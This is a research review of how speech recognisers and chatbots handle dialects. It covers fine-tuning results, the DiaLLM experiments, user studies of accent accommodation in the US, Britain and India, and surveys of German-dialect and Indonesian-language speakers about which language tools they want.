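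Problems can remain even after a big fall in the error rate. Franzini and Ducceschi (2026), in *Fine-Tuning South Tyrolean Dialect-to-Standard German ASR with AlpiLinK*, report that their current model makes transcription much faster but still has trouble with distinctive dialect forms, names, punctuation and the mixing of languages. Names and dialect forms are often the words a listener most needs, so someone searching an archive for a village or a grandmother's surname may not find it, even in a transcript with few errors overall.

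The 2025 study lists improving the model's performance across South Tyrol's dialects as future work. Whisper's scores varied considerably even between Venetian towns, so a model trained on speakers from one valley may not do as well in the next.

*Fine-tuning Whisper Large-v2 for Swiss-German* (2025), a presentation from the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland (FHNW), reports that the original Whisper had trouble with the dialects of Valais, Bern and Basel, but that its results varied much less between dialects after further training on Swiss German. This suggests that neighbouring dialects can share the benefit of further training, at least when the training data cover the region.

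Bar, De Marco and Labaka (2025) found limits to this in translating Swiss German speech into Standard German text. Training on all the available Swiss German data gave the best results, but their experiments with individual dialects suggested that learning one dialect can make a model worse at another, as happens with languages when a model of fixed size has to learn too many. Adding Standard German recordings lowered the BLEU score by 2.29 points, so more data from a closely related variety does not always help.

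Further training can also damage abilities the original system had. *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications* (2024), which also concerns Swiss German, found that a version of Whisper trained only on single sentences lost the ability to mark when words were spoken and did worse than the original. Losing those timings is a serious fault in a subtitling program, and an error rate measured on short clips wouldn't reveal it.

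### Training with misspellings

Another way to narrow the gap needs no dialect data. Developers randomly change some letters in standard sentences and train the model on the altered versions, so that it relies less on exact spellings. Platzgummer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Aepli and Sennrich as an example. The idea is that dialect spellings often differ from standard ones by only a few letters, as "Versteasch" does from "Verstehst", so a model trained on small changes should make fewer errors on dialect text.

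The method takes few resources, and one set of altered sentences could help with several related dialects. But random errors can't teach a model that "Bitzelwasser" is fizzy water or that "be" can describe a habit. They may also do little for current chatbots, which already handle misspellings well. In Yang's experiments, scrambled letters reduced the models' accuracy much less than AAE did. Spelling noise therefore seems more promising for smaller models that learn a single task, such as sorting customers' messages.

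### Why reading a dialect doesn't teach a model to write it

Painter and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to teach chatbots both skills. For DiaLLM, they further trained three small open-weight models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties from places such as India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They then trained the models on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows scores before and after these two steps on a set of English comprehension tests and on a version of those tests with AAE features added by rule.

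| Model | Standard English, before | Standard English, after | AAE, before | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The dialect gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen3 became much better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its score on standard English fell. Gemma's gap shrank from 10.0 points to 7.1 even though it got worse at both. A company could report Gemma's smaller gap as progress on dialect fairness, although no user would be better off.

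It is also unclear whether the dialect text produced Qwen3's improvement. After training on the corpus, all three models scored lower on the AAE tests. Qwen3 and Llama recovered only after the ordinary instruction training, which did not deliberately include dialect, and Gemma hardly recovered at all. Finding out what the corpus contributed would require comparing these models with ones given only the instruction training. Damage to standard performance may not be inevitable, however. Painter and colleagues cite work by Khan and others that narrowed the gap in Québec French with limited losses on general tests.

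The models' replies contained almost no dialect features, either after training on the 20 million tokens or after the ordinary instruction training. One reason may be that much of the corpus is formal text, such as legal proceedings and academic writing. Another may be that "something" is far more common than "summat" in the text the models learned from, so they are more likely to produce the standard word.

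The models produced dialect after Painter and colleagues trained them on replies that a program had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two people familiar with each variety compared Llama's new replies with ordinary ones. Excluding ties, they judged the new replies more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance.

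A more dialectal reply is not necessarily a good one. One model trained on Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", which follows a recorded pattern of Indian English but may sound like a caricature to an Indian reader. The judges voted on how dialectal the replies were, not on whether anyone would want to read them.

Painter and colleagues then tried to improve the writing by rewarding the models for using more dialect features while keeping the meaning. An automatic classifier detected the features, which came from eWAVE, the atlas of English grammar. GRPO produced the most features by this count, but a language model acting as judge rated its replies the least dialectal of the three methods for every variety, and the human judges also favoured other methods. The Singapore team's Moroccan Arabic system had failed similarly, meeting a classifier's criteria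 without writing well.

Scores on the comprehension tests hardly changed as the models learned to write in a particular variety. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed both the new dialect and the faults in it. Checking the writing requires speakers of the variety, and six judges were too few to support firm conclusions, especially for Australian English, on which they barely agreed.

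DiaLLM would be difficult to repeat for most dialects because it relied on a corpus of about a million words for each variety, an atlas of grammatical features and a program for converting standard English into dialect. The South Tyrolean project managed with a few hours of recordings because its system only had to turn dialect speech into Standard German text, which Whisper could already produce.

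## What users report about living with the failures

A word error rate measures how accurately a tool transcribes a single attempt at a sentence. When the tool gets it wrong, the speaker has to repeat the sentence, rephrase it, type it or give up. Tests on recordings can't show which of these people choose or how they feel about it, so researchers have to ask them. Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of English in the United States about such experiences in *This Wasn't Made for Me*.

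### Four American communities

Liang and Wassink gathered the answers between July 2023 and August 2025. The 86 participants in Atlanta were mainly Black speakers whom the team had met at community centres and a conference of Black engineers. On the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, they recruited 61 people by word of mouth, including speakers of French Creole. The 43 in Miami Beach were university students and staff, many with Caribbean backgrounds, and most of the 25 in Tucson were Native American. All the participants said they regularly used voice technology. They answered multiple-choice and open questions, aloud to an interviewer or online.

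| | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice technology ignores my cultural, ethnic or racial background | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% | 53% |
| Assistants take what I say out of context | 37% | 48% | 70% | 76% | 51% |
| Speaking clearly enough takes too much effort | 28% | 38% | 40% | 60% | 37% |
| I feel self-conscious about how I speak | 17% | 36% | 26% | 44% | 27% |
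| I would give voice samples or feedback to improve the systems | 62% | 85% | 88% | 76% | 75% |

In their open answers, participants explained what they meant by being ignored. One Gulf Coast participant said Siri misunderstood most of the names with Black cultural roots in her contacts and rang the wrong person. A Miami Beach participant of Guyanese heritage wanted a Caribbean Alexa that would know both the Creole and the culture, which would take more than accurate transcription.

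The differences between the sites are less reliable than the overall figures. Tucson's 72% represents 18 people, and the team recruited participants there through a Yaqui cultural centre and a Native American student centre, where people may think more than most about how institutions treat them. Participants in Atlanta answered an earlier version of the questionnaire with some different options.

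Despite their complaints, 75% of participants were willing to contribute, 18% might, and 7% refused. About 63% would also pay for a service that recognised their speech better. The other 37% are hard to interpret, because the only answer that declined payment also said that the participant should be compensated. Some of them may have objected only to paying. But at least one Atlanta participant, who had felt embarrassed and defeated by the failures, offered to record samples and expected to be paid for doing so.

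When asked how often they expected voice recognition to understand their dialect or accent, 28% of respondents said always and 54% said about three-quarters of the time. Liang and Wassink treat these answers as a standard the products fail to meet. But "expect" can mean "predict", and regular users may have been describing their experience. If so, about four in five thought the tools would understand them most of the time, which is a much milder complaint.

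### Repeating, over-articulating and switching variety

In sociolinguistics, accommodation means changing your speech to suit a listener. Liang and Wassink asked participants what they did when a system failed to understand them. Participants could choose several answers, but some options were available only in Atlanta (86 people) and others only at the other three sites (129 people).

| Response to a failure | Share | People asked |
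|---|---|---|
| Repeat what I said | 83% | 215 |
| Speak louder | 73% | 129 |
| Slow down | 71% | 129 |
| Do the task manually | 69% | 129 |
| Enunciate more | 67% | 129 |
| Change my words or phrases | 60% | 129 |
| Change the way I speak or switch variety | 58% | 86 |
| Just stop using it | 50% | 215 |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 27% | 215 |
| Get another person to do it | 22% | 215 |

Repeating a request takes a few seconds and may be enough if a passing lorry caused the error. Over-articulating, or pronouncing each word with exaggerated care, takes more effort and may not help. If a recogniser mistakes a Tennessee speaker's "feast" for "faced", saying it louder with the same vowel may well produce the same mistake. Switching to the standard variety means replacing the dialect's sounds, words or grammar, for example by saying "he's a pastor" instead of "he a pastor". Many speakers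 find this the most uncomfortable change because they associate it with hiding who they are. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it".

Speakers of mainstream English also repeat themselves to their phones, and people generally talk more slowly and loudly to machines than to each other. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the 83% is due to dialect. The answers about switching variety are better evidence of a burden that mainstream speakers don't share.

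Recordings confirm at least some of this accommodation. *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) compared how people spoke to an imagined voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. According to AIP Publishing, all 19 participants were Black adults who had had problems with voice technology. They spoke more slowly to the assistant and varied their pitch less. How often they reported recognition errors did not explain the size of these changes. Accommodation may therefore be partly a habit people bring to any machine, and if so, it could continue for a while after the recogniser improves. However, the experiment measured only speed and pitch and included no speakers of other varieties.

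In an earlier study, *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) observed how people adapted when using a real device. They asked 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit to put health questions to a Google Home speaker. When one participant said she was a borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes, the speaker cut her off and gave general information about glucose intolerance. Another asked, "how do I find if I'm diabetic", and got no useful answer until she changed it to "what do I do if I'm diabetic". Others dropped a question and asked about something else, which matters more for a question about medicine than for a request for a song.

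Before they started, some participants had assumed they would have to speak something closer to standard English. They avoided words such as "fixin" and flattened their intonation. Several said that having to plan a question defeated the purpose of asking it aloud.

Not all of these difficulties came from dialect. More than half of the participants had never used a smart speaker, and all but two had trouble with the phrase that wakes it up. They often said "Google" or "Hi Google" instead of "Hey Google", a mistake any beginner might make. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background mattered more than age or inexperience, but they could not show this because they did not observe white beginners of the same age.

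In *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) found that the failures also affected people outside their conversations with the device. They interviewed 19 speakers of African American English (AAE) in 2021, recruiting some through staff groups at a large technology company. One was a researcher who interviewed Black patients and had to correct the automatic transcripts by hand, which slowed her research. Another had given up talking to his Google Home and let his daughter do it.

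The interviews also covered writing tools. One participant objected that the writing checker Grammarly treated deliberate AAE as a typing error. Another switched off automatic correction for text messages but loved it for work emails. The same person may want a tool to leave her dialect alone in some contexts and remove it in others, so a single "dialect support" setting would serve her badly.

### Who gets the blame

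Liang and Wassink found that some people felt a system's mistakes were their own fault even when they knew the system had not been designed for them. A Tucson participant's first thought was always to wonder what she was doing wrong, although she also said that the user was not really to blame. An Atlanta participant felt inadequate speaking her own first language. These accounts come from open answers, and Liang and Wassink don't say how many people gave similar ones. The 27% who felt self-conscious don't give us that number, because a person can be self-conscious about her speech and still blame the phone.

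The best available count comes from a smaller, older study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), in which 30 African Americans kept a video and written diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Because they recorded events as they happened, the results depend less on memory than questionnaire answers do. Five of the 30 (17%) attributed errors to the way they had spoken or misspoken. More blamed the technology, most often saying that its designers had not prepared it for accents and slang.

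Nearly all of the diarists (28 of 30) said they changed how they spoke to get better results. But the researchers, several of whom worked at Google, had chosen only people who had already experienced errors and believed their way of speaking caused them, so this result can't be used to estimate how many African Americans adapt their speech. Of the same selected group, 77% felt frustrated by errors, about half felt angry and about a third felt anxious.

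People in this group disagreed about the role of race. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed that they had to change how they talked because the technology did not understand people of their racial group, while 8 strongly disagreed. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some errors, such as calling the wrong contact, may be just as common for other users.

The people Cunningham and colleagues interviewed tended to blame the companies. Some thought there were too few Black programmers, and others thought the systems had learned from too few Black speakers. The second explanation fits what researchers know about training data. The first is harder to test, and one participant pointed out that hiring Black staff would achieve little if they did not feel able to speak up.

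### Britain and India

People in Britain also change how they speak to voice assistants. Carrie's *Voice-activated AI makes local speech patterns even more important* discusses a survey by the Life Science Centre, a museum in Newcastle. 79% of visitors to an exhibition on robots said that they had a regional accent and altered their speech for voice assistants. Museum visitors are a convenience sample, so the exact figure means little.

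Carrie, a linguist, thinks the changes are mostly slight and familiar. People already speak more slowly and carefully on the telephone or in a job interview, and doing so for a smart speaker a few times a day won't wipe out their accents. One of the older adults in Harrington's study made a similar comparison, saying that Black Americans switched all the time, depending on whom they were talking to. Harrington and colleagues consider this a reason for concern, because people now have to adjust their speech for a device at home, when they used to do so mainly in public. The two views are compatible, since an accent can survive even if its speakers resent having to hide it.

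British users seem less upset by the failures. *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022), commissioned by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, ran a three-week online forum with 100 smart speaker users, deliberately including some who said they had strong regional accents. The most common complaint was that speakers ignored commands or did the wrong thing, and people with strong accents felt this particularly. But participants generally considered these problems minor irritations, and the vast majority liked their speakers.

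The results probably differ from those of the American studies partly because the questions did. Ofcom asked about smart speakers in general, while Liang and Wassink asked people to recall a time when a system had trouble with their way of speaking. The "minor irritations" finding also covers all 100 users, who used the speakers largely for music and radio. For most of them, a strong accent was not the main difficulty. Mistakes matter more in banking, and *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a banking assistant's trouble with Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents can still lead to wrong or missing responses. Race may also be part of the explanation, since a white Scot whose phone mishears him has less reason to connect it with discrimination elsewhere.

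Interviews in India suggest that how much a failure bothers users also depends on where it happens, which error counts don't measure. In a study led by Emmanuel Mogaji, described in Keele University's *Tech companies must ensure that AI assistants can understand more accents*, users minded less when an assistant failed to understand them in private than at a party or in an office. Some felt angry or ashamed, including when a relative tried to correct their accent afterwards.

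Speakers of regional accents in Britain and India report some of the same frustration and adjustment as the American participants, but the evidence that they suffer as much is weak. All of these studies concern English, so they are a poor guide to how people feel in places such as German-speaking Switzerland, where people routinely switch to the standard language for certain purposes.

### People who give up

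Half of Liang and Wassink's participants chose "I just stop using it" from a list of ways to deal with a problem. All of the participants also said they used voice technology regularly, so many probably meant that they gave up on a particular task or device, although Liang and Wassink interpret the answer as abandoning the technology completely.

People who have abandoned these tools are mostly missing from the research. Liang and Wassink's participants all reported regular use, Mengesha and colleagues required use at least a few times a month, and Ofcom's forum consisted of current users. The people with the worst experiences may therefore be the least likely to take part. But people with a grievance may be keener to answer questions about dialect and voice technology, which would make the problem look more common than it is. Liang and Wassink also analysed only 215 of the 494 people they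 recruited. The rest either did not meet the background criteria or left too much of the questionnaire unfinished, and their experiences may have differed.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap can widen when people give up on a system. They no longer correct its mistakes or supply it with examples of their speech, so it improves less for their community and more of its members leave. The argument is plausible for products that learn from their users, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect. People who keep using a system but change how they speak to it could have a similar effect. If a speaker puts on a "white voice" and Siri understands her, the company's records show a successful request in something close to mainstream English and no sign that she had to change anything.

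Companies could look for some of these hidden burdens. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) suggest counting how often users correct a system's output, type instead of speaking, or switch to mainstream English. The first two would be fairly easy to count from a product's records. Detecting a switch is harder because the company would need to know how the person normally talks.

Self-reports can't establish whether dialect caused a particular failure, and none of these studies compared participants' complaints with the error rates on their own speech. One reason may be that researchers divide the work by field. Of the 44 papers in the 2025 review by Cunningham and colleagues, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, where researchers mostly measure disparities, and 11 came from the study of how people use computers, where they mostly don't. Liang and Wassink's questionnaire ended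 by inviting respondents to record a voice sample. Running such recordings through a speech recogniser would show whether the people who complained most also had the highest error rates.

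## The survey of German dialect speakers

In 2023, Blaschke and colleagues described 13 kinds of language tool to speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, such as Low German, and asked whether each should exist. Most of these tools did not exist for the respondents' dialects.

### The questionnaire and the people who answered it

The questionnaire was online for three weeks in September and October 2023. It was in German and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete. The team shared it by word of mouth, on social media, and through mailing lists and dialect and heritage societies. For example, *German Dialect Speakers Needed for Online Survey* (Blaschke, 2023) asked readers of a mailing list for linguists to forward it to dialect speakers they knew. The questionnaire reached 441 people, of whom 327 spoke a dialect and completed it.

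Most respondents knew their dialect well. It was the mother tongue of 71%, and 52% spoke it every day. Nearly three-quarters spoke a dialect from Germany, 14% a dialect from Switzerland and 6% a dialect from Austria. The rest belonged to small communities in Italy, France, the Netherlands and Romania. About half were in their twenties or thirties. Only 14% had heard of any language tool for their dialect, so most respondents had to imagine the tools they were judging.

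Respondents read an explanation of each kind of tool, a sentence or two long, and then rated statements such as "There should be chatbots who respond in my dialect". They could choose one of five answers, from "yes, absolutely" to "no, I don't think this is useful", or say that they could not judge. The table counts the top two answers as "for" and the bottom two as "against". Several of the figures come from a poster by Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, *What language technologies do speakers of German dialects want?*, which gives rounded shares for each answer, so the sums may be off by a percentage point.

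| Tool | For | Against | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that understands dialect | 71% | 20% | 3.75 |
| Dialect speech to written Standard German | 61% | 26% | 3.46 |
| Dialect speech to written dialect | 58% | 32% | 3.38 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% | 30% | 3.29 |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% | 35% | 3.17 |
| Assistant that answers in dialect | 48% | 36% | 3.14 |
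| Speech synthesis from dialect text | 47% | 35% | 3.13 |
| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43% | 43% | 2.94 |
| Translation from Standard German into dialect | 37% | 51% | 2.71 |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 36% | 49% | 2.73 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% | 46% | 2.76 |
| Translation from a foreign language into dialect | 25% | 60% | 2.39 |
| Spellchecker for dialect | 25% | 59% | 2.38 |

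(The text of the paper attributes the lowest translation score to translation from dialect into a foreign language, but its own table of averages and the poster both show that it was the other direction.)

No tool pleased everybody, but a quarter of respondents supported even the least popular ones. People who liked one tool also tended to like the others, so some of the disagreement is about dialect technology in general.

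Later papers sometimes make the respondents sound more enthusiastic than they were. Bui and colleagues, who tested language models on Mainz vocabulary, cite the survey as showing that many German dialect speakers want to use such models in their own dialects. The survey supports this for chatbots that understand dialect, which just over half of respondents wanted, but more respondents opposed than supported chatbots that answer in dialect.

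### Input before output

For most tools, respondents were more willing to have a machine understand their dialect than produce it. Support for assistants that understand dialect was 23 percentage points higher than for assistants that answer in it, and the gap for chatbots was 18 points. Translation from dialect into Standard German was 15 points more popular than translation the other way.

The optional comments give the best evidence of respondents' reasons. There were only 25 on assistants and chatbots and 41 on translation, so they can show what some people were thinking but not how common each view was. Several respondents worried that the output would not match their dialect closely enough. Blaschke's lecture *Dialect NLP* (2026) quotes some of the comments in translation. One respondent expected many people to be constantly annoyed because they would put things slightly differently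 themselves. Another wrote, "Too much technology is harmful for my dialect", and added that dialects come from the heart.

Better software might satisfy the first respondent but not the second. The survey can't show how many opponents of dialect output held each view, because the statements did not specify how well the tool would work. Some people may have imagined a tool that was fluent in their local dialect, and others one that imitated it badly.

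Respondents also differed in how closely they wanted a dialect-speaking assistant or chatbot to match their own version of the dialect. On a scale from 1 (it should match exactly) to 5 (they didn't mind which version it used), people who spoke the most traditional dialects averaged 2.7, and those whose speech was closest to Standard German averaged 3.7. Systems tend to do worse the further a dialect is from the standard, so developers will have the most trouble matching the speech of the people who care most about an exact match.

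A later experiment suggests that the worry about accuracy was reasonable. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) compared nine language models, most of them small, to find one that could write Bavarian. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did best. In 2025, 76 Bavarian speakers rated nine of its sentences and one translated by a person. On a scale from 0 to 3, the model's sentences averaged 1.1 for being in dialect at all, compared with 2.5 for the human translation. When respondents rated whether they would say such a sentence themselves, the model averaged 1.4 and the human translation only 1.8.

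The human sentence was clearly Bavarian, but many Bavarians would not have said it that way. It did better with people from the translator's region. One sentence is weak evidence, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current chatbots may well write better Bavarian. But a system that wrote one town's dialect perfectly would probably still sound slightly foreign in the next town, as the first respondent expected.

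Transcription is an exception to the preference for dialect input over dialect output. Support for turning dialect speech into written dialect was only 3 points lower than for turning it into written Standard German. One possible reason is that a transcript uses words the speaker has already chosen, so the program may misspell them but doesn't have to compose its own sentences in dialect.

### Spelling without rules

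Nearly two-thirds of respondents (65%) opposed a standard spelling for their dialect. This largely explains why spellcheckers came last, since a spellchecker needs a correct form to compare each word with. *Saar-Voice* (Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recordings in the dialect of Saarbrücken in south-west Germany, gives "Zeidung", "Tseidung" and "Dsaidung" as spellings of the local word for newspaper. A checker that accepted only "Zeidung" would insult people who use the other spellings by correcting them in their own dialect. Accepting all three would avoid this, but the checker would catch fewer typing errors.

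Blaschke quotes one respondent who saw the lack of rules as the beauty of writing in dialect, because everyone can write as they speak. The respondent thought this especially important because a dialect can vary even within a small area. A standard spelling would have to match the speech of some places better than others.

Some of the opposition comes from people who write dialect themselves. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) wrote it at least occasionally, most often in text messages, yet 53% agreed that it was mainly a spoken form and unsuitable for written communication. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents write a dialect that they consider unsuitable for writing. Their answers make more sense if they were thinking of official letters rather than messages to family.

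Most respondents (63%) also said they found other people's dialect writing easy to read, so they had little practical need for a common spelling. But they may have had more practice than most dialect speakers, who Oberkircher and colleagues think read dialect rather poorly because they seldom see it in print.

Respondents who wanted a standard spelling were more likely to want each tool that involves written dialect or produces spoken dialect, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.47. Views on spelling therefore help predict who will want a dialect chatbot or spellchecker, but there are many exceptions. The correlations don't show that one attitude causes the other. A wish to use dialect in every part of life may lead someone to want both a spelling standard and the tools.

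### Speech before text

Respondents preferred voice assistants to chatbots by 19 points when the tool only had to understand dialect, and by 14 points when it had to answer in dialect. This fits how most of them use language. They speak dialect with family and friends but learned to read and write in Standard German, so typing a question in the standard takes little extra effort. One respondent remarked that anyone who can google can probably manage Standard German. Another had seen older people struggle with voice assistants because of their dialect.

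However, the assistants and chatbots in the survey differed in more than their use of speech or text. The questionnaire described assistants as programs that answer spoken or written questions and carry out commands, with Siri and Alexa as examples. It described chatbots as programs for text conversations, such as ChatGPT, which was then less than a year old. Some people may have preferred assistants because they already had one at home or wanted something that could set a timer.

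The result influenced the researchers' later work. In an earlier talk, also called *Dialect NLP* (2025), Blaschke said her personal takeaway from the survey was to work on new speech projects. One of these tested speech recognisers on Bavarian children's stories.

### Switzerland and the Low German north

The overall ranking hides large differences between regions. Blaschke and colleagues compared Swiss and Low German speakers with the other respondents from Germany and Austria. These are the average scores for some of the tools and for the statement that the dialect should have a standard spelling:

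| | Low German (58 people) | Rest of Germany and Austria (191) | Switzerland (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Spellchecker | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Assistant that understands dialect | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Dialect speech to written Standard German | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Dialect speech to written dialect | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Speech synthesis | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Translation from Standard German into dialect | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
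| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Search engine | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Among the Swiss, 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect. They were also more interested in speech recognition than the other German and Austrian respondents, whether the transcript was in dialect or in Standard German, but even less interested in spellcheckers. This is as one would expect in a country where people speak dialect all day and write mostly in Standard German. A Swiss user who dictates a work email in dialect, for example, needs the text in Standard German. About half of the Swiss respondents already knew of a tool for their dialect, compared with about a tenth of the other Germans and Austrians, so the questions were less hypothetical for them.

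The usual summary of the survey does not fit Low German speakers well. They gave spellcheckers 3.7, although spellcheckers came last overall, and they rated five of the 13 tools above assistants that understand dialect. They also favoured chatbots that answer in dialect and all four kinds of translation more than the other Germans and Austrians did. A spelling norm may seem less intrusive to them because Low German is further from Standard German than the other varieties in the survey and already has several proposed spelling systems.

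Low German speakers also seem to want the tools for a different reason, which is to make their language more attractive to younger people. Their average agreement that more language technology would do this was 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.7 among Swiss speakers. Swiss children learn dialect at home, whereas Low German has been losing speakers for generations, and a Low German spellchecker could help people learning to write the language. In the whole sample, 54% thought that more tools would make their dialect more attractive to young people, but only 31% expected to use the dialect more often themselves.

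The Low German respondents were also older on average, and about 70% of them were working to preserve their language, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians, which complicates the comparison. Activism alone probably doesn't explain the difference, at least for spellcheckers, which activists from all regions together rated only 2.9. But the researchers did not separate the effects of region, age and activism, and could hardly have done so reliably with 58 people.

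Platzgummer and colleagues point out that this is the only survey to touch on what speakers of South Tyrolean dialects want, and that it did not examine them separately. They suspect that needs may differ where a dialect exists alongside a second national language, in this case Italian. That is plausible, but respondents from Italy, France, the Netherlands and Romania together made up only about 8% of the sample, or some 26 people, too few for a meaningful breakdown. South Tyroleans later asked for a tool that transcribes dialect speech into Standard German text, which was the second most popular type of tool in the survey.

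### Without the activists

Of the respondents, 115 (35%) said they were actively involved in preserving their dialect. Some belonged to dialect societies or taught, while others counted speaking dialect in public or with children as preservation. Because these respondents might welcome anything that supports their dialect, Blaschke and colleagues recalculated the ranking from the other 212 respondents' answers.

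The order hardly changed. Chatbots that understand dialect swapped places with transcription into dialect, and assistants that answer in dialect swapped with translation into Standard German, but the scores within each pair were nearly equal. The score for assistants that understand dialect even rose slightly, from 3.75 to 3.80.

But support for some tools fell when the activists were excluded. With everyone included, seven tools scored above 3, the neutral point. Without the activists, only five did, and one of those, the assistant that answers in dialect, scored 3.01. Spellcheckers fell from 2.38 to 2.08 and search engines from 2.94 to 2.69. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, but the percentages for tools that write or speak dialect are probably too high for dialect speakers in general.

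### How far to trust the answers

Even without the activists, the respondents aren't a representative sample, so 71% can't be taken as the share of all German dialect speakers who want a dialect-friendly Alexa. People who volunteer for a 15-minute questionnaire about dialect and technology are likely to feel strongly about one or the other, and some respondents heard about it through linguists. An online questionnaire also misses people who rarely use the internet. These may include the older people who, according to one respondent, struggle with voice assistants.

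The answers also show which tools respondents consider useful, not which ones they would use themselves. Blaschke and colleagues considered asking about personal use, but left it out to keep the questionnaire short and because they doubted that people could predict it accurately. A respondent who thinks there should be assistants that understand dialect may have someone else in mind, such as a grandmother. The questionnaire did include a general statement that respondents themselves use the language technology they consider useful. Agreement averaged between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5, which is too weak to assume that people would use a tool because they consider it useful. A company would need to offer a dialect assistant to find out how many customers it would attract.

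Opposition is even harder to interpret, because the most negative answer was that the tool would not be useful. Someone who thinks a dialect chatbot would be pointless and someone who thinks it would damage the dialect would both have chosen that answer. The difference matters for deciding what to build, because people can ignore a pointless tool, but if a chatbot fills the internet with bad Bavarian, even Bavarians who never use it may have to read the results. The comment about harm shows that at least one respondent had this concern, and a further question could have shown how many others shared it.

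The survey is also three years old. It distinguished between voice assistants and typed chatbots, which made sense in 2023, but people now talk to chatbots too. A respondent who wanted Siri to understand dialect but saw no need to type dialect into ChatGPT might now want to speak it to ChatGPT. Many more people also have some experience of AI to judge by. In a representative survey of 1,003 people in 2026, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, found that 58% of people aged 16 and over use AI. But experience does not necessarily make people more enthusiastic, and the share who saw AI mainly as a danger rose from 23% to 27% in a year.

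No one appears to have repeated the survey on a similar scale. The closest thing to a follow-up is a short questionnaire that Oberkircher and colleagues based on it and gave to the nine people who recorded the Saarbrücken collection. Eight of them wanted more digital applications for the dialects of the Saarland, and one was neutral. Eight also agreed that language technology can help to preserve dialects, and again one was neutral. They disagreed on whether there should be a standard spelling.

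These nine were acquaintances of the research team who had volunteered, unpaid, to spend an hour or more recording dialect sentences, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. The published answers also concern dialect applications in general, so they can't show whether people still prefer dialect input to dialect output. Repeating the 2023 questionnaire would be cheap, and respondents could hear a current system speak their dialect before being asked whether they want one.

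## Surveys of speakers in Indonesia, Europe and creole communities

German dialect speakers ranked voice assistants first among 13 kinds of tool in 2023, while speakers of Indonesia's regional languages ranked them last among six in 2024. The Indonesian ranking comes from *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025), whose questionnaire was partly based on the German one.

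Indonesia has about 280 million people and more than 700 regional languages, alongside Indonesian, the national standard language. Most of the regional languages are separate languages, not dialects of Indonesian. Someone who knows only Indonesian can't follow Javanese, for example, whereas a Berliner can partly follow Bavarian. In the survey, 88% of respondents said they often met people whose regional language they could not understand.

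### Six tools and 70 languages

Al Kautsar and colleagues ran their questionnaire online, in Indonesian, for two months from October 2024. They circulated it through language teachers, universities, journalists and regional-language communities, and raffled ten cash prizes. Of the 861 people who answered, 811 passed simple attention checks, such as picking out the colour from a list of five words. They spoke 70 languages and came from 35 of Indonesia's 38 provinces. Nearly 60% spoke Javanese, Sundanese, Bugis or Minangkabau, so most of the other languages had only a few speakers in the survey.

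Respondents rated every tool except translation as "very important" (3 points), "important" (2), "not very important" (1) or "not important" (0). A tool's importance score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, so a tool that everyone called "important" would score 0.667.

| Tool | Everyone (811) | Western provinces (574) | Eastern provinces (237) | Stable languages (566) | Endangered languages (196) |
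|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.896 |
| Translation | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.804 |
| Grammar checker | 0.696 | 0.675 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.740 |
| Speech synthesis | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.737 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Speech recognition | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.663 | 0.731 |
| Assistant | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.737 | 0.642 | 0.723 |

(One of the paper's tables gives 0.675 for speech recognition in the west, but its other figures imply 0.657.)

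Assistants came last, but only 0.032 below grammar checkers, about a tenth of the distance between adjacent answer options. They scored slightly higher than speech recognition in the eastern provinces and among respondents born in 1997 or later.

Search has a large lead, but the wording of the question may have contributed to it. Respondents rated how important the other tools were "for your needs", but how important search was "for regional languages". Someone who would never type a query in Javanese could still think that the language should have a search engine.

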